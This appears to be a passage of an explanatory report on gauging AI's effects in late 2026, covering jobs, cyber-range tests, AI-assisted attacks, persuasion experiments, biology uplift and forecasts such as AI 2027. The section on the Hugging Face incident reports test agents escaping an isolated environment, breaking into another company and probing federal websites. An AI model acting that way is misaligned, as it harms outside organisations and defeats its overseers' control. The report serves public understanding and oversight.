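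Dominski and colleagues report that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no rise in unemployment among new graduates through the summer of 2026. A rise would be expected if AI were shutting young people out of work altogether. Fairlie and Wu's measure can include graduates who have never had a job, whom the figures by occupation miss, but it counts a law graduate working in a café as employed. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years, so there is little sign that the unemployment figures miss a large shift into such jobs.

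These findings are compatible with the payroll study. A 23-year-old who would once have answered phones for an insurer may now work in a hospital, which lowers employment in an occupation exposed to AI without adding to unemployment. Dominski and colleagues also find the strongest decline among young people without degrees, whom a study of graduates leaves out. Evidence from the Nordic countries is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. Employers there can buy the same models, but several studies using administrative data found little effect on young workers.

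Comparing employers would be a better test than comparing occupations. Researchers would need payroll records linked to logs of AI use, like those He and colleagues had for one company's developers. They could then see whether shops that use AI to answer customers hire fewer 23-year-olds than similar shops that don't.

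## Effects on security and public opinion

A single user may be enough for AI to affect security or public opinion, so these effects can come sooner than AI's effects on a company's payroll, which require the company to start using it. A criminal who uses an agent to break into a restaurant-booking service may expose the personal data of a million diners, even if neither the diners nor the service chose to use AI. A political campaign can send AI-written arguments to people who have never opened a chatbot. A developer that makes a mistake while testing an agent can damage another company's systems before the agent has any customers.

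Attackers can use a system that is too unreliable for most businesses. A shop owner can't let an agent issue refunds if it gets only 30% of them right, but an attacker whose agent breaks into 30% of its targets can try more targets. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). In practice, a failed attempt may alert defenders and make the next one harder.

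### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

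In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference from the earlier version is weak evidence of progress by itself. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

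AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate that would make the horizons almost six times longer in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

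As with METR's general measurements, the test is nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also timed people on little more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The February trend doesn't depend on any one model, though, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5 months whichever one is left out.

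The Last Ones, a simulated network, was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, and models weren't penalised for setting off security alerts. AISI also gave the models access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

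AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a cybersecurity range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building the range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

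Several of the earlier limits remain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automatic protection but no security team, and that it was small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict them. However, larger budgets or a person guiding the agents could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

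The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, doesn't regard the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it warns that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Attacks on real organisations

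Criminals can cause damage without the most capable models. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and some have interrupted services or breached systems. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers use cheap open models or buy access to others from illegal resellers. They exploit old weaknesses, but much faster than before. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* cites the NCSC's warning that AI tools can find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

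The extra damage AI has caused is harder to measure, because some of these attackers would have struck anyway. The NCSC's annual report lists 80 nationally significant incidents, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. That figure includes attacks made without AI and covers the year to 31 August, before the rise that began in September.

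Attackers may soon have better models too. AISI found that a recent open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Once someone has downloaded a model, the company that released it can't cut off access to that copy, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

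Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first. While testing their own security, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers released corrected versions, but each organisation that uses Brotli still has to install one. A single attacker can exploit a newly found flaw immediately, before a defence has spread widely enough to protect most people.

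### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Unlike AISI's simulations, this attack hit a real company. It happened because a test went wrong, and no customer or criminal was directing the agents.

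Outsiders know only part of what happened. OpenAI let researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it set the terms and limited them to one week of a two-month episode. The researchers used AI to help analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found this AI "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

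OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and in September it paused training of its latest models. Reports differ on what led to the second pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead links it to a research model that gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access.

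OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One developer's mistakes can therefore reach many outsiders, though the organisations notified were not necessarily harmed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, said that agents had accessed no private information on its site.

Other testers have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one test acted against real people. AISI had resumed most of its testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

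### AI against expert persuaders

A persuasive campaign needs people's attention, but it can work without breaking into any system. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can persuade people once it has their attention, in four experiments involving 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a randomly assigned AI model or person, without being told which, and rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

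The human experts had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were able to prepare for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The AI models still won every comparison:

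| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't clearly improve their results. Restricting the AI was much more effective. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

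AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. A campaign that doesn't care about the truth would therefore lose little persuasive power by using a model that invents facts.

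In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a neutral chat.

### What this can't show about elections

These experiments don't show that AI can swing an election. Participants were paid and usually spent 14 minutes on a political conversation, while a voter can delete a campaign's message without reading it. A campaign could use AI to hold 10,000 conversations in an evening, as many as a canvasser has in a career, but only if it found that many people willing to talk.

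The experiments measured opinions on policies, not votes. A voter whose agreement rises from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, and even if she comes to support it, she may still support the same party. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus is also a much smaller decision than choosing a government.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A conversation the day before a vote might therefore matter more than one held months earlier. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

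Elections also differ from the experiments in that rival campaigns answer each other. If both sides used equally persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. If only one side could afford the best models, or if AI companies kept their models from arguing for certain positions, the advantage could last longer. Voters also hear from friends and relatives, and although AI is more persuasive than strangers, it may not be more persuasive than people voters already trust.

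### Where AI helped less

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. In its laboratory trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

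The trial may have missed a benefit from AI, because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through the individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

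AISI found that leading models had far surpassed PhD-level experts at answering biology questions. In another AISI study, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virus experiment with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But carrying out a plan also takes practical skill, which may be easier to learn by watching someone. Participants in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models.

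The trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice, so its result isn't directly comparable with the latest cyber tests. Two results from almost the same time show agents' uneven abilities more clearly. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could take over AISI's simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In June, agents fully completed only about a fifth of OSWorld 2.0's computer tasks.

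A cyberattack, like the software port of Bun, gives an agent quick feedback on each step, while laboratory work requires a person to do the physical tasks. An AI system can therefore pose a severe threat in one field while it is still weak in others. For example, an agent that isn't reliable enough to manage a hospital's appointments could still disable its computer systems.

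## Describing disruption stage by stage

Another way to name the stages is by their effects on jobs, security and public opinion. Researchers call AI transformative if it changes society enough, no matter how little it resembles a human mind.

### Scales based on effects

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known definition of transformative AI in 2016. He defined it as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A large collection of narrow programs could qualify if together they changed life as much as farming or factories did.

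Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that it is unclear what would make a change "comparable". They also note that consultants and governments use "transforming" for much smaller changes, such as new software in banking. They therefore propose three levels:

| Level | What the AI could do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
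| Narrowly transformative | Change one field, such as warfare or education, in a practically irreversible way | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Change most important parts of life in this way, for example by raising productivity throughout the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Do all that and radically change the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

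A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however determined, knowledgeable and well resourced. Taking electricity away now would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is also very hard to replace, but its effects are small. The levels of disruption therefore also depend on how many parts of life a change affects and how large the change is.

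### Can anyone apply the levels in time?

Because of the word "could", an analyst can assign a level before anything has changed, but the level is then a forecast. One expert might call today's cyber agents narrowly transformative because they could permanently change conflict between states. Another might disagree, and counting past attacks would not settle the argument because both experts are making claims about the future.

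If the levels covered only changes that have already happened, analysts would have to wait to apply the middle and top ones. The main sign of the middle level is higher productivity throughout the economy, which often comes only after people have built other inventions around the new technology. The top level takes even longer to recognise. The industrial revolution in Britain lasted from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, and an observer counting steam engines in 1780 could not have known that the growth they started would continue to the present.

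It is sometimes obvious at once that a change is irreversible. For example, an analyst can record an open-weight model as permanently available on the day its developer releases it, though it may take years to find out how much people do with it.

The levels also don't have to arrive in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to anything broader, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say a radical change could come without smaller ones as a warning. Their scale helps people explain what size of change they expect, or classify one long afterwards, but it is much less useful for following AI from month to month.

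### Two ways to write a scenario

A scenario describes in advance how a stage might come about. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, along a single dated timeline that splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. They wrote the story one period at a time, so that each step had to follow from the last, then scrapped the draft and started again.

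The dates make the story easy to check, and the detail shows how events might affect each other. For example, better coding agents speed up OpenBrain's research, which also makes its models better at hacking. But each added detail makes the story less likely. If a story contained ten independent events, each with a 90% chance, the chance of all ten happening would be only 35% (0.9^10). Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones can be worth exploring even when they are improbable.

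A scenario that follows a single path can also give a false impression of what its authors believe. A note later added to AI 2027 explains that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, all earlier years combined 5%, and no later year more than 10%. 2027 is then her most likely single year, but she still gives a 75% chance that AGI comes later or never.

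*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios with two endings each instead of a single path. The scenarios are based on whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete, and some further factors. The paper lists the assumptions behind each scenario.

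In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. In one ending, a mild "AI winter" gives people time to adapt. In the other, a huge training run succeeds after all, and a rival openly releases a similar model. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

Listing each scenario's assumptions helps readers see which scenarios are out of date. "Plateau" was right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. But in that scenario progress also levels off by late 2026, and by then the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from about half a percent to 62.7% in six months. A reader might therefore dismiss the whole scenario, including its warning about open models. That warning doesn't depend on a plateau, and British officials have since reported that criminals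 are using such models.

CFG's approach is better for testing a policy against several futures. A city deciding whether to strengthen its computer security could ask whether the spending would pay off in all five scenarios. The scenarios are less useful for deciding when to spend, because CFG chose them partly to provoke thought and readers can't treat them as equally likely. Adoption speed is also not one of the two main variables, so the scenarios could leave out a future with fast research and slow adoption.

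### Grading AI 2027

Because *AI 2027* includes dates and numbers, its authors could check it against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
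| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Pace is the time a change was predicted to take divided by the time it took. The scenario came out in April 2025 and predicted that the valuation would be reached about two months later. It took six months, so the pace was about one third by this simple measure. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose only 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the predicted 13.

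The overall figure depends on how such results are combined. The forecasters averaged them by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected version, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

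By August 2026 the grade had improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Actual progress may have moved somewhat closer to the predicted pace, but the two grades cover different predictions because the update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench Verified that had gone badly. Lifland and his coauthors also judged that their account of mid-2026, in which China's government combines the country's AI projects, was mostly wrong.

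A small change in pace can move a distant date by months. An event set 24 months after the scenario's publication would take 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, arriving in May 2028, or 32 months at 75%, arriving in December 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace, although in the scenario, AI speeds up its own development.

### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November, METR published new evidence about that speed-up from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR put the rate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not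 the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

METR's assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's staff surveys, because METR saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed employees. In informal polls, staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. If those estimates were even roughly right, most of the individual gains did not speed up the company's overall progress.

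The estimate is uncertain. METR would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the period it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard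 to tell by how much.

Five days later, the *AI 2027* forecasters changed their minds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to METR's 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). It says this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

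All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the new speed-up, but a later date when the simulations must also show a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

So a scenario can be behind schedule on the average of many measures but ahead on one. The forecasters have reason to give that measure extra weight, because a faster research loop would make later events happen sooner. But they published quickly, warned of possible errors and relied on METR's report more than on any other source. Naam points to contrary evidence that, from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed at 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations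 from METR's chart implied.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also brought his forecast forward, and now thinks AI that can fully improve itself is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he relied partly on TasteVal, a test of research judgement in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts. The test has only eight tasks, and it measures how well an AI designs experiments and interprets results, not whether it can choose a problem worth studying.

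### Why forecast dates differ by decades

Forecasts of "AGI" range from the next year or two to the middle of the century. The table shows medians unless it gives a probability.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
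| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April to May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

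The automated-coder dates come from Kokotajlo (2026), who had moved his own forward from late 2029 and reported that Lifland had moved his from early 2032. These dates can shift a lot with a single input. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

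`months to automated coder = doubling time × log2((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))`

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. These give 5 × log2(19 / 1), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. With a present uplift of 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same formula gives 44 months and a date in spring 2030.

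Two other methods, which extrapolate from time horizons and from company revenue, gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased.

Lifland's automated-coder date and the expert panel's AGI date are about 20 years apart. An automated coder only has to replace the programmers at an AI company, while AGI in the panel's sense must also outperform most lawyers, accountants and managers. On Metaculus, switching to a harder definition, which also includes the physical task of building a model car, adds a little over four years to the forecast. Similar numbers of people answered both questions.

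Lifland's own forecasts suggest that the change of definition accounts for no more than about two of the 20 years. In early 2026 he expected superintelligence about two years after full coding automation, which would put it at roughly mid-2032 if coding is fully automated in mid-2030 (medians don't add up exactly). The panel's AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence, so on his view it should arrive by then. Most of the rest of the 20 years comes from a real disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

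Someone who expects the need for chips, experiments and good ideas to slow automated coders for years would do this conversion differently. If she puts 15 years between automated coding and AGI, the definition accounts for three-quarters of the gap. No conversion between the two milestones is neutral, because forecasters also disagree about the time between them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but different AGI dates if one doubts that the benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

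The expert panel's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures Project's dates since August assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not prove them wrong. The expert panel and the Metaculus forecasters both answered before METR published its November findings.

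### A procedure for one field at a time

An analyst can describe present disruption without choosing between these dates. The following procedure takes one field at a time.

1. Choose a field narrow enough to measure, such as software development. "The economy" is too broad.
2. Record four things separately: capability (what AI can do at its best), reliability (how often it succeeds), use (how much work people give it) and effect (what has changed as a result).
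3. Choose a measurable indicator and a threshold for each, preferably before looking at the latest results.
4. Write down what would move the field forward or back.
5. Date every entry, name the system or organisation it comes from, and write "unknown" where nobody has measured anything.

The next table applies this to four fields, using the latest figures available in December 2026. The thresholds are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably set them higher or lower.

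| Field | Entry | Latest evidence | Illustrative threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household assistance | Capability | Alexa+ ordered a pizza in one review, while Siri AI offered to phone instead (autumn 2026) | Completes half of 200 varied tasks that involve another company | Unknown |
| | Reliability | Unfinished Siri features reportedly worked between two-thirds and 80% of the time (March 2025) | 98% of bookings correct without help | Unknown for current products |
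| | Use | Amazon offered Alexa+ to all US and Canadian customers, with no count of bookings (July 2026) | A quarter of owners hand over a booking each month | Unknown |
| | Effect | No estimate (December 2026) | Users save an hour a week compared with a randomly chosen group without the assistant | Unknown |
| Software development | Capability | 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | Eight hours | Yes, on test tasks |
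| | Reliability | 80% time horizon of about four hours for the same model (2026) | Eight hours | No |
| | Use | AI reviewed 84% of code changes at one company (April 2026) | Half of code changes across a broad sample of firms | Unknown |
| | Effect | AI raised software releases by 30%, without a matching rise in downloads (September 2026) | Releases double and downloads rise with them | No |
| AI research | Capability | Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at designing and interpreting experiments on eight tasks (autumn 2026) | Also beats them at choosing problems | No evidence yet |
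| | Reliability | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours (October 2026) | 80% | No |
| | Use | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development (August 2026) | Half, at two or more companies | No |
| | Effect | AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, on the AI Futures Project's reading of METR (November 2026) | Twice as fast because of AI alone | Possibly, given the uncertainty |
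| Cybersecurity | Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened simulated network (December 2026) | One success on such a network | Yes |
| | Reliability | It succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with no security team defending (December 2026) | Nine in ten against a staffed defence | Unknown |
| | Use | Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, without a count (late 2026) | AI plays a part in half of nationally significant incidents | Unknown |
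| | Effect | 80 such incidents in Britain, with or without AI (year to August 2026) | The number doubles and investigators can trace most of the rise to AI | Unknown |

Household assistance has the most gaps, although millions of people own the products. A company or consumer group could fill the first two gaps by testing Alexa+ and Siri AI on the same few hundred bookings. If restaurants blocked outside agents, capability would fall even though the models had not got worse. A legal dispute like the one that kept Siri AI off iPhones in the European Union would reduce use but not capability.

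In software development, more finished programs that people choose to download would move the effect entry forward, but more code alone would not. A sudden rise in the share of changes that developers have to undo would move the reliability entry back. An entry can also move back because someone corrects a measurement, as METR did in March when it shortened recent models' 50% horizons. The analyst should label that as a correction, since the models had not become weaker.

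AI research would move to a later stage if outside investigators found a similar speed-up at a second company. If a longer comparison period lowered METR's estimate for Anthropic towards 1.4, the effect entry would move back. OpenAI's pause in September briefly reduced how much the company used its best models but did not make them less capable.

In cybersecurity, even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 attempts in about one series out of 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). An analyst would learn more from testing the agent against a network defended by people than from another dozen runs on the same network. If organisations installed security updates faster, attacks could have less effect even as the agents improved.

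### Common mistakes

The four entries don't reduce well to one score or a single ranking of the fields. Cybersecurity leads on test results, while software development has better evidence about effects. A line from Siri to superintelligence would also put household assistance near the bottom and wrongly imply that it had to pass through every later stage. An assistant could book every dinner correctly and save people hours a week without ever being able to do research.

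People also mistake a benchmark record for a new stage. The TasteVal result belongs in the capability row for AI research but not in the other three rows, because it doesn't show how often the model succeeds in a laboratory, how much work researchers give it or whether they make progress faster. Naam's comparison of METR's chart with OpenAI's real tasks is a reason not to copy a test result into the reliability row. But it would also be a mistake to ignore the record because the other rows haven't changed, since capability often changes first.

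A demonstration can also be mistaken for evidence of use. *AI 2027* avoided this mistake when it predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents that could order a burrito, and that those agents would struggle to attract widespread use. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and the AI Futures Project judged both parts of the prediction correct. The animation belonged in the capability row. Filling in the row for use would have required a count of the trips that customers booked.
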